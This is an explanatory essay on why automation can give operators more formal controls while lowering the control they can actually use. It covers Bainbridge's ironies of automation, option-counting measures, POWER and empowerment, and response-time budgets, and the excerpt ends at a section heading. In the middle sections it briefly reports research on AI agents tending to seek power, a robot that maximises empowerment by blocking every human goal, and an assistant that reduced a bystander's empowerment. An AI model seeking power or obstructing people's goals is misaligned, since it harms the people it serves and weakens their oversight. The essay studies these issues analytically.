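# Why operators can gain formal options while losing control they can use

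## Formal options, exercisable options and the operator's job

Automation, the use of machines and computers for tasks that people would otherwise do, seldom removes people altogether. An airliner still has pilots, a chemical plant still has control room staff, and the person who sets an AI agent to work can usually still stop it. These people are operators, who are responsible for supervising a machine and stepping in when something goes wrong. Operators of automated systems often keep every control their predecessors had and gain several new ones, but they may be less able than their predecessors to get the result they want in an emergency. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have been trying to explain this for more than forty years.

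### From acting to supervising

Controlling a process means repeating a loop of measuring, comparing the reading with a target and adjusting. A worker who keeps a tank at 60 degrees by watching a thermometer and turning a valve closes that loop by hand. When a computer with a sensor and a motorised valve closes it instead, the worker's job becomes what Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) called supervisory control in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. The operator sets the starting conditions, watches, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy likened the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff standing between the operator and the process.

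Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop, also wrote in *Automation* that supervision consists of planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Direct work on the process, which used to fill the whole shift, is now mainly confined to intervening. The supervisor still chooses the goals, and Sheridan and Hennessy held that no design can remove that role entirely, because a human has to be able to set subgoals. But the system now depends more on the operator's decisions than on manual work, and errors in those decisions can cause it to fail.

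### Bainbridge's argument

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in the United States had a serious accident, and investigators found operator errors among the causes. According to Strauch's 2017 paper *Ironies of Automation*, managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for operators to be taken out of such systems. The best-known answer to those calls was a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Strauch's paper is a tribute to hers and borrows her title.

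*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who think operators are unreliable and so automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. Operators must monitor the automatic system and, when it is not working properly, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new level smoothly and with very few actions, while beginners made the output swing around the target. Such skill decays without use, especially the fine judgement of how large a correction to make and when. A former expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore control the plant like a beginner and make its output swing. That operator will also struggle to tell whether the swings come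 from the original fault or from their own corrections, and will have extra work to do in counteracting their mistakes. Because the plant is already behaving abnormally and needs unusual actions, taking over demands more skill than ordinary running did.

Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people use it less often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. An operator also needs to understand what the plant is doing now and what it is about to do. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that understanding, but an operator who is called by an alarm to act immediately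 has to decide without it.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways the worse duty, though it looks easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Unskilled staff cannot do the job either because, as *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates her argument, they would not know what they were looking at. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the designer installed it to decide faster than a person and take more variables into account. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault, since it keeps compensating for the drift until the drift is too large to control.

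The paradox, according to Bainbridge, is that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could perform. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training, because they call on their operators least. Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on simulators, but noted that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of. For failures that run their course in a few seconds, Bainbridge argued that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

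The paper's argument rests mostly on laboratory psychology and knowledge of plants, not on measurements of the same operators before and after automation. Some early evidence supports it. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. Other results, several of them in Bainbridge's own review, support it less clearly. One study found that performance was better with manual control on a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot reported more planning during aircraft emergencies, apparently because they no longer had to fly by hand while they thought. Bainbridge also accepted that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice. The argument is therefore strongest where a machine does the ordinary work for long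 stretches and returns control only in rare, hard cases.

### The valve and the automatic mode

A small invented plant shows exactly what such an operator has lost. Cooling water flows to a tank of reacting chemicals through a valve with three settings: closed, half open and fully open. At first the operator works the valve by hand. Later the company adds an automatic mode, in which the operator picks one of four target temperatures and a computer moves the valve. To save water, the computer never opens it more than halfway. The manual handle stays in place, and the operator may switch to manual at any time.

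A formal option is an action the operator is permitted and equipped to take, whether or not they could carry it out successfully in the circumstances. The old console offered three formal options and the new one offers seven.

Suppose an impure batch reacts faster than usual. The cooling valve is only half open, and the tank will overheat within ten minutes unless someone opens the valve fully. For the operator to save the tank, five things must happen in order. The table gives an invented probability for each, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

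| Condition | At the console | Running by hand | After years on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees that the tank is warming abnormally | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Diagnose | The operator works out that the batch is running hot and needs more water than it is getting | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Choose | The operator decides to open the valve fully | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Execute | The operator sets the valve correctly, leaving automatic mode first if it is on | 0.98 | 0.80 |
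| Take effect | The extra water cools the tank before it overheats | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| All five | | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Each figure is the chance of completing a step if all earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of completing all five is their product. No single step in the last column looks hopeless, but the operator's chance of completing all five is roughly one in three.

An exercisable option is a formal option that the operator could notice the need for, choose, carry out and have take effect in time, with at least a stated probability. Diagnosis has its own row in the table because an operator can see that something is wrong and still respond to the wrong problem. If the plant requires a probability of 0.85, fully opening the valve was exercisable under the old arrangement but no longer is, even though the handle, the pipe and the permission have not changed. If it required only 0.3,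 the option would be exercisable on both consoles, so a claim that an operator "can" intervene means little without a stated probability.

Exercisable control, the wider notion, is how reliably the operator can bring about whichever outcome they choose from a range. The range is essential, because a machine that held the tank at 60 degrees no matter what anyone asked for might be very safe but would give the operator no control over the temperature.

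The automatic mode may well increase exercisable control on most days. Suppose it delivers the chosen temperature on 99 of every 100 ordinary shifts, a person working the valve does so on 95, and a bad batch turns up once in a thousand shifts. Averaged over all shifts, the operator gets the chosen temperature about 99 per cent of the time with the machine and 95 per cent without it. The operator loses control only in the bad batches, which are too rare to change the average much. Anyone who says that automation has raised or lowered an operator's control therefore has to specify the circumstances.

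### Similar distinctions in law and philosophy

Legal authority is what people most easily confuse with an exercisable option. A rulebook that entitles the operator to switch to manual provides the permission in a formal option, but does not affect whether the switch will help. Operators can also have the ability without the authority. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless management was present. They evidently had the means, and perhaps the skill, to run it that way, but not their employer's approval.

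Philosophers make a related distinction between what a person can do in general and what they can do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. The player has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires everything needed for a serve to be in place. The political theorist Peter Morriss made a similar distinction central to the study of power in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). He uses "ability" for what someone could do given suitable conditions and "ableness" for what they can do in the conditions that actually hold. An off-duty operator at home has the ability to cool the tank but not the ableness.

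Exercisable options are close to ableness, but they explicitly depend on knowledge. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz discusses Maisy, who stands in front of a safe without knowing the combination. Her fingers could turn the dial to the right numbers, yet most people would deny that she can open the safe. The same problem arises in voting. In *Ableness and ability*, Dowding (1990) argued that Morriss's distinction fails logically, though something like it matters for thinking about power and liberty. His test case was the pivotal voter, the committee member whose vote happens to decide the result. That vote is powerful only under certain conditions, and the voter's power depends on realising that those conditions obtain. Morriss defended the distinction again in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*. Whether or not the distinction holds, a valve that would save a tank is no use to an operator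 who does not know that the tank needs saving.

An operator who would succeed if they tried might still lose control of the tank, because people do not try to fix what they have not noticed. An exercisable option therefore requires more than the best-known philosophical analysis of ability, on which a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this analysis along with its critics. Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* also distinguishes an ability that a person keeps without any opportunity to use it from one that holds across a wide range of circumstances. A certificate may show that an operator has kept the skill of manual control without showing that it extends beyond calm conditions.

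The contrast between formal and effective freedom comes from work on justice. The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging how people fare by their "actual ability to do the different things a person has reason to value" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *[CA 02] The helicopter view* (2014)). On this view, counting the goods people hold is not enough because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains, people differ in how well they can convert goods into real opportunities. Controls on a console are goods in this sense, and training and timely information help operators convert them. But Sen is concerned with whole lives and what people have reason to value, whereas exercisable control may cover only ten minutes at a console and does not depend on whether the operator's chosen outcome is a good one.

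Morriss argued that reducing power to the resources behind it is a mistake, which he called the vehicle fallacy. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replied that the reduction is sound if we measure resources in relation to their setting. The power of money, for example, depends on how much everyone else has. By the same reasoning, a count of controls might be a sound measure of an operator's power if, unlike a bare count, it rated each control against the speed of the process and the state of the person using it.

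### Four gaps

Four things separate the options an operator formally holds from those the operator can use.

- **Time.** The time budget, which runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment after which no action can prevent the harm, may be shorter than the operator needs.
- **Skill.** The operator may have lost, or never acquired, the practice that diagnosis and manual control require.
- **Visibility.** The operator may be unable to see the machine state, meaning the mode, plan or internal condition that determines what an action will do.
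- **Latency.** An override may act too weakly, or its latency, the delay between the command and its effect on the outcome, may be too long.

None of these gaps removes a control from the console, so a measure that only counts available actions will miss them all. More refined measures exist, such as empowerment, which rates an agent by how much its actions can influence what its sensors later register. Can any of these measures detect a loss of control while the list of options grows?

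## What option counts and empowerment measure

Researchers in several fields have tried to measure how much a person or machine can do. Economists have counted a person's options. AI theorists have taken the best result an agent could get for each of many possible goals and averaged those results. Artificial life researchers have calculated, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. All three measures stay the same or rise when a designer adds a control and leaves the old ones working as before. Automating the tank therefore cannot lower them, even though its operator is now much less likely to open the valve in time.

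### Counting options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms that a ranking of sets of options by the freedom they offer should meet. They left out how good the options are and what the chooser wants because they were interested in freedom for its own sake.

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: all sets with only one option offer the same freedom. An operator who can only close a valve has no more choice than one who can only open it.
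2. Strict monotonicity: two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing an option they share.

The only ranking that meets all three conditions orders sets by the number of options in them. Suppose there are four options, a, b, c and d. The sets {a} and {b} tie because each has a single option. Adding c to both must preserve the tie, so {a, c} ties with {b, c}. The sets {c} and {d} also tie, so adding b to both makes {b, c} tie with {b, d}. Therefore {a, c} ties with {b, d}, even though they share no options. The same steps show that every pair ties with every other pair, every set of three with every other set of three, and so on. Strict monotonicity then ranks larger sets above smaller ones. Since {a, b} ranks above {a}, adding c to both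 shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}, and therefore above every other pair.

This ranking depends only on the number of formal options, so the tank's new console, with seven, ranks higher in freedom than the old one, with three.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting options a "naive" principle and regarded their theorem as close to an impossibility result. Each axiom looks reasonable, but together they lead to a rule too crude to accept, so at least one must be rejected. Pattanaik and Xu suspected the independence axiom, because their framework doesn't record how similar two options are. If one console can only set the valve to 50 per cent open and another can only close it, the two tie. If both consoles then gain a second setting, 51 per cent open, independence requires them to tie again, although the first operator can barely change the flow of water and the second can turn most of it on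 or off.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which one matters most to the result. If a second option can leave freedom unchanged but cannot reduce it, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets offer equal freedom. If independence applies only to adding options and not to removing them, sets may also be ranked by their number of options up to some ceiling, beyond which more options make no difference. Foster concluded that the key assumption is the indifference between single options, which treats being stuck with an excellent option as no better than being stuck with a terrible one. An economist who knows what the chooser prefers has little reason to accept that assumption. But even under Foster's weaker conditions, adding an option never lowers a set's ranking.

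### Average optimal value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether highly capable AI agents would tend to seek power. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and writes the measure as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word. Turner and colleagues designed the measure for AI agents, but nothing in the mathematics prevents applying it to a person at a console.

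The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent occupies one of several states, takes an action and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A reward function gives every state a number and so represents a goal. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The optimal value of a state is the most reward that any policy could collect from there onwards, when each step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Then

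POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function, V is the optimal value of s under that reward function, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front rescales the total so it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore the normalised average of optimal value over many goals.

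For example, a console might have four buttons, each of which reliably takes the machine to a different, lasting result. If the reward for each result is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an operator who can pick the best available result gets an average of 1/2 with one result, 2/3 with two, 4/5 with four and 8/9 with eight. Adding four working automatic modes to the four buttons thus raises POWER from 0.80 to about 0.89.

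For each goal, the definition uses the optimal policy, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix, where they point out that some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win the lottery.

In a more formal example, an agent chooses between a left state and a right state, where the number of available actions is ten billion digits long. From the left state, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With rewards drawn as before, POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left, because an optimal agent can choose among three final states on the right and only two on the left. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never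 find the two actions that lead to the third and fourth states. As far as it knows, the right state leads only to the fifth, which is worth 1/2 on average, so it has more usable power on the left.

To handle such cases, Turner and colleagues defined a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about for each goal instead of the optimal one. This version rises as the agent learns. By the same logic, it would fall if an operator forgot how to run a plant by hand, though the paper does not discuss forgetting. Its main theorems concern the version that uses optimal policies.

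### Empowerment

The biologically motivated measure, empowerment, comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005), which sought a general-purpose drive that could guide an animal or robot without anyone specifying a task. One inspiration was the board game Othello, in which strategy improved once players paid attention to mobility, the number of moves open to them. But a plain count of actions can mislead, because different actions may have the same result and one action may have several results. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by the same three researchers, gives the example of an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result. That agent has no control, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has two options.

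They borrowed their solution from the theory of communication. Think of the operator as sending a message by pressing a button, and of the sensor reading that follows as the message received. The machine and its surroundings are the channel between them, which a table of probabilities p(s | a) describes completely: the chance of reading s after action a. Mutual information is how much the reading reveals, on average, about which action came before it:

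I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

The sum runs over all actions and readings, and p(s) is the overall probability of each reading. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Mutual information depends on how often the operator uses each button. If the operator always presses the same one, the reading gives an observer no new information about which button was pressed. Channel capacity removes this dependence because it is the largest value of I(A; S) over all distributions p(a). Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's action, or sequence of n actions, to its subsequent sensor readings.

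If the display shows a different reading for the result of each of the four reliable buttons, an operator who presses each button a quarter of the time produces each reading with probability 1/4. Each of the four terms in the sum is then 1/4 × log₂ 4, or half a bit, for a total of 2 bits. No other distribution of presses gives a higher total, so empowerment is 2 bits. Adding four automatic modes with four new results raises it to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the modes only produced the four old results by another route, empowerment would stay at 2 bits.

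A simpler console has two faulty buttons, each of which produces the other's result 10 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the buttons are used equally often starts with one bit of uncertainty about which one the operator pressed. After seeing the result, the observer is only 90 per cent sure. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the capacity is 0.53 bits, down from 1 bit for reliable buttons. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) described empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about. By that measure, the faulty buttons give the operator about 1.4 effective states instead of 2.

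A misfire rate of 10 per cent reduces the capacity by nearly half because an operator cannot tell in advance which presses will go wrong. A misfire rate of 90 per cent gives the same score, since an observer can work out which button the operator probably pressed by assuming the opposite of what the result suggests. If the buttons always did the opposite of their labels, empowerment would return to a full bit. An operator who knew about the swap could still get the intended result, but one who trusted the labels would get the wrong result every time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) recounts the same point from research on assistive interfaces, where randomly rearranging the keys does not change how much information passes from commands to the next state.

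The table compares these consoles. For POWER it again assumes lasting results with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Console | Option count | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reliable buttons | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two buttons that misfire 10% of the time | 2 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Two buttons that misfire 90% of the time | 2 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Two buttons with swapped labels | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
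| Four reliable buttons | 4 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Four buttons and four modes that repeat their results | 8 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Four buttons and four modes with new results | 8 | 0.89 | 3.00 |

POWER and empowerment are clearly better than a bare count because they fall when a machine becomes unreliable and do not rise when a designer adds a redundant control. But neither can represent an unreliable operator, so the 10 per cent in the table has to come from the machine. If the buttons work perfectly but the operator's hand slips one time in ten, the action is whichever button it hits, and empowerment is still 1 bit. An analyst could redraw the channel to start with the operator's intention, but that would be a different measure and would need data on the operator.

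Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent that could move one square at a time on a grid. Over five moves it could reach 61 squares, for an empowerment of log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. When they added a box the agent could push and see, empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now also influence where the box ended up. When the agent could not see the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. A console that stops displaying the results of the operator's actions therefore reduces the operator's empowerment. Uncertainty about the machine's mode and delays in its response can reduce it too.

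An empowerment score also depends on how many steps ahead it covers. Turner and colleagues criticised empowerment because this number is arbitrary, and they constructed an environment in which the score keeps alternating between odd and even numbers of steps.

Jung and colleagues defended empowerment partly by its value in emergencies. They argued that an agent in a state with high empowerment is best placed to move quickly to many different states if something happens, like a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick. Goalkeepers can use that position because they train constantly to dive either way and are watching the ball. An operator who is out of practice after years without touching the manual controls may have many options available but not realize that an emergency has begun.

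### Why the measures cannot fall

A measure is monotone if it never falls when an option is added and everything else stays the same. Option counting is monotone by definition. POWER is monotone because an optimal agent can ignore a new option and keep the policy that was already best for each goal. The optimal value for each goal therefore stays the same or rises, and so does the average over goals. This holds for any distribution of goals, as long as adding the option does not change the distribution.

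For two different states, Turner and colleagues proved a weaker result, that the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals. It can have less if someone cares only about a result that the other state offers. This exception does not apply to a console that keeps all its old results.

Adding actions cannot lower empowerment, because the new actions can be given zero probability. Suppose an operator with four buttons gets the maximum of 2 bits by pressing each a quarter of the time. With eight controls, the operator could still press those four equally often and never use the others, which would give the same 2 bits. Empowerment is the channel capacity, the maximum over all distributions of actions, so it must be at least 2 bits. This assumes that the sensors and the number of steps stay the same.

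The case against these measures can now be set out in five steps.

1. Automation keeps the operator's old options, with their old effects, and adds new ones.
2. The measure is monotone.
3. Therefore the measure cannot fall when the machine arrives.
4. Exercisable control can fall when the machine arrives.
5. Therefore the measure can stay level or rise while exercisable control falls.

In the tank example, each of the three manual valve settings produces a different flow, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Empowerment rises to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, if the four automatic temperatures produce four further results, and stays at 1.58 if they add nothing new. Meanwhile, the operator's chance of saving the tank from a bad batch drops, in invented figures, from 0.90 to 0.36. POWER for the goal of saving the tank does not change, because the optimal policy, opening the valve fully,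 works as well as before.

The third step does not follow from the second alone. Monotonicity applies when an option is added and everything else stays the same, but automation changes the operator as well as the console. The third step therefore also requires that the measure not depend on the operator's skill, attention or knowledge. All three measures meet this requirement, so the conclusion holds, but monotonicity is only part of the explanation. The measures also would not fall if an operator lost the skill of manual control without any automation, perhaps after a long illness.

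### When the machine resists the operator

The argument assumes that the old options keep their effects, but often they do not. An automatic system may ignore a command, alter it or work against it, which can reduce empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a human's empowerment in the presence of a robot so that the robot's behaviour is part of the channel between the human's actions and the resulting states. To find the chance that a human action leads to a given state, they average over everything the robot might do, weighted by how likely the robot is to do it. If a computer reversed an operator's commands one time in ten, the empowerment provided by two otherwise reliable buttons would fall from 1 bit to 0.53, as it would if a mechanical fault reversed them equally often. If the computer reversed them half the time, empowerment would fall to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also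 cite a preprint reporting that an assistant which maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of randomly generated environments, so a machine can cause such losses without being designed to obstruct people.

Empowerment can stay level or rise when a machine blocks the operator's controls, because new options can make up for lost ones. Suppose automation adds four modes with four new results to the four-button console, but the computer now ignores the manual buttons, so pressing them changes nothing. The operator can choose among five results, the four new ones and no change, which gives 2.32 bits, up from the original 2. If the designer had added only two modes, the operator would have three results and 1.58 bits. Whether the score rises or falls depends on how many new results the designer adds, and the score would be the same even if the blocked buttons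 were the ones that prevented an explosion.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a general version of this and gave a small example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot policy lets the person reach any goal but freezes a board of seven switches. The person can then produce 13 distinguishable histories, because they can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps or reach none, and empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Another policy blocks all four goals but leaves the switches free. At every step the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the second policy, even though it blocks every goal.

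This matters in practice because researchers have suggested using empowerment this way. Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should keep human empowerment high, as one of three rules to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Others have trained AI assistants to raise people's empowerment or an approximation of it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the measure leaves out bounded rationality and the attainment of goals, and they propose a goal-based measure instead.

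Automation can also change an old option in a smaller way, by adding a step to it. The tank operator used to turn the handle and now has to leave automatic mode first. The operator can no longer fully open the valve in one action, so empowerment measured one action ahead may fall. In two actions, the operator can still fully open it. Two actions is the more sensible horizon for a tank that takes ten minutes to overheat, since one extra switch is hardly an obstacle to someone who knows about it. Over that horizon, however, the measure does not reflect the loss.

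The argument therefore applies to machines that don't interfere when the operator asks them not to. Designers usually intend automation to work this way, and when it does, managers are most likely to believe that the operator has lost nothing.

### Weighting options by quality

Option counts treat all options alike, but seven poor options are not obviously better than three good ones, and settings of 50 and 51 per cent on a console are nearly the same option. Economists have produced many measures that account for quality or similarity, and Foster reviews a large number of them. These measures capture freedom better in several respects, but they are still monotone, meaning that adding an option never lowers the score.

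The simplest weighted measure gives each option a weight according to its value and adds up the weights. If fully opening the valve has a weight of 10 and every other setting has a weight of 1, the old console scores 12 and the new one 16. Adding options cannot lower the total unless a new option has a negative weight. *Maximizing freedom of decision*, an axiomatic treatment of the subject, also concludes that adding options never makes a set worse. It assumes that no set of options ranks below the empty set, and it includes an independence condition like Pattanaik and Xu's. Since any group of new options is then at least as good as nothing, adding the old options to both sides makes the old and new options together at least as good as the old ones alone.

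Another approach values a set by its best option, assuming the chooser will take it. The old best option is still available after automation, so the value cannot fall. Adding options also cannot lower measures that combine the best option with the number of options. Accounting for similarity between options does not change this. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing sets by the range their options cover as well as by how many there are. This handles nearly identical options, such as the 50 and 51 per cent settings, but a new option cannot narrow the range.

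A more sophisticated measure, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, allows for people who do not yet know what they will want. It calculates how good the best available option would be under each set of preferences a person might turn out to have, then averages those values, weighted by how likely each set is. Apart from the discounting, it has the same form as POWER, which comes from a different field and a later decade. As with POWER, adding options never lowers it, because the chooser picks the best option once their preferences are known.

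Foster says all these measures assume that the person has full information and full control when choosing from the set. He notes that monotonicity fails if chance picks the option, because adding one of below-average quality makes the expected result worse, and also if a mortal enemy picks it, because extra options can then only hurt. He also cites the economist Walter Bossert's criticism that Pattanaik and Xu's approach presumes people never end up with an undesirable option by accident.

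A real operator chooses better than chance but not perfectly. During the bad batch, only one setting saves the tank. An operator choosing at random has a 1 in 3 chance of finding it on the old console and a 1 in 7 chance on the new one. An operator who recognises the right setting 80 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses succeeds 87 per cent of the time on the old console and 83 per cent on the new one. This small loss comes entirely from the added options, because the operator's skill and the old controls are unchanged. A measure that allowed for guessing could therefore fall when options are added, so it would not be monotone.

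Perhaps the weights should reflect how likely the operator is to use each option successfully. Foster suggests, for a different purpose, letting options belong to a set by degrees, from 0 to 1, and adding up the degrees. If each degree were the operator's chance of using that option successfully, a loss of skill would reduce the score for the options it affected.

Adding up the values can still hide a loss of control. Suppose that on an ordinary shift each of the three manual settings drops from 0.95 to 0.60 through lack of practice, while four automatic settings are added at 0.99 each. The total rises from 2.85 to 5.76. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the operator had about twice as much control, even though the manual settings, the ones that matter if the computer fails, had become much less dependable. A useful measure has to score different circumstances separately,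 or at least give the rare and dangerous ones enough weight to affect the total noticeably.

### How far the divergence goes

Supporters of empowerment can fairly say that it was never meant to predict what anyone will achieve. Klyubin and colleagues described it as how much an agent "could do in principle", and distinguished this from the change the agent actually makes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise describe the distribution that maximises capacity as "not a model of what the human will do". Empowerment is an upper limit on influence, which can be useful even if nobody reaches it.

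Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how this ceiling limits the pursuit of goals. If a person can reliably reach whichever of several separate goals they hold, an observer can work out from the outcome which goal it was. The outcome can't carry more information about the goal than the person's empowerment, so someone who can reach any one of four such goals on demand must have at least 2 bits. If automation reduces an operator's empowerment to 1 bit, they cannot reliably reach all four, however skilled they are. A high score is very little evidence of control, because an operator can have 9 bits and still be unable to reach any of the four, as the board of switches shows.

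The scores tend to agree in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes, and compared empowerment with a score based on the person's chances of reaching each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean that the two scores always put the states in the same order. This gives some support for using empowerment as a rough guide to an environment, but less for applying it to operators. The simulated person had no lapses of skill or attention and always chose the action most likely to achieve the goal, and every outcome was a goal that someone might hold.

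That leaves the claim that exercisable control falls when automation arrives. The tank example shows that such a fall is consistent with all three measures, but its figures are invented, so they can't show whether the fall happens in real plants or cockpits, or how large it is. The small loss from guessing among more options would hardly justify Bainbridge's warnings about automation. For the divergence to matter in practice, operators must lose much more than that when they have to step in. The evidence has to come from studies of people at work, and one of the easiest things to check is how long they have to act.

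## Too little time and attention to use an option

An operator who intervenes in an emergency has to complete several steps before harm becomes unavoidable. Automation can slow each step and also leave less time to complete them all.

### The time budget

An intervention succeeds only if everything it requires fits within the time budget, which ends when even an action that works instantly would come too late:

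time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + delay before the action works ≤ time budget

The tank example gave a probability for each of the same five steps, but the steps also take time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tank will overheat ten minutes after it first shows signs of warming. An operator who has been working the valve by hand takes one minute to notice, two to diagnose the bad batch, half a minute to decide and another half to open the valve. If the extra water needs two minutes to work, the whole intervention takes six minutes. An operator who has been leaving the valve to the computer might need three minutes to notice, four to diagnose, one to decide and half a minute to act. With the same two minutes for the water, that makes ten and a half minutes, so the tank overheats even though the operator got every step right.

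Automation can also shorten the time an operator has to act. As Bainbridge described, a controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault delays its first visible sign. The operator may then have only a few minutes to respond to a fault that began an hour ago.

### The chance of responding in time

Response times vary between operators, and the same operator's speed varies from day to day. Human reliability analysis, the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people will fail at critical tasks, therefore uses the probability that an operator will respond in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has funded research on estimating the chance that an operator's task will take longer than the time available.

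A common model assumes that response times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. This suits response times because none can be shorter than zero, most fall fairly close together and a few are very long. The probability of responding in time is then

P = Φ(ln(available time / median time needed) / σ)

The available time is the time budget minus any delay before the action takes effect. Half of all responses take less than the median time needed, and σ measures how widely response times vary. Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x.

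This example uses a median of 10 seconds and a σ of 0.6, which are illustrative values and not measurements of any real operator. With 5 seconds available, the ratio of available time to the median is one half, and its logarithm is −0.69. Dividing by 0.6 gives −1.16. About 12 per cent of the bell curve lies below that point, so the operator has about a 12 per cent chance of succeeding. With 10 seconds, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50 per cent; with 20 seconds, it is about 88 per cent. The table adds a second operator, who needs a median of 15 seconds because of a distraction.

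| Time available | Alert operator (median 10 seconds) | Distracted operator (median 15 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12% | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 88% | 68% |
| 40 seconds | 99% | 95% |

The distraction lowers the probability that the operator responds in time by 25 percentage points when 10 seconds are available, but by only 4 points when 40 are. Slower responses matter most when the time available is close to the time the operator needs. If a plant requires a probability of 0.85 before it calls an option exercisable, the alert operator needs about 19 seconds. Cutting the time available from 20 seconds to 10 would make the option fail that requirement, even though nothing on the console would change.

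Designers who rely on average response times can leave operators too little time to act. The alert operator's average response time is about 12 seconds, two seconds more than the median, because a few responses are very slow. If a designer allowed exactly 12 seconds, nearly four in ten responses would come too late. Designers take the same risk whenever they assume a response time in advance, as Boeing did for pilots of the 737 MAX.

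The curve approaches 100 per cent as the available time grows, so it accounts only for failures caused by slowness. It leaves out operators who settle on the wrong diagnosis and may never take the right action, as well as the chance of carrying out an action wrongly, which analysts usually estimate separately. The curve also assumes that the time people need does not depend on the time they have, but for drivers it does.

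### Taking over from an automated car

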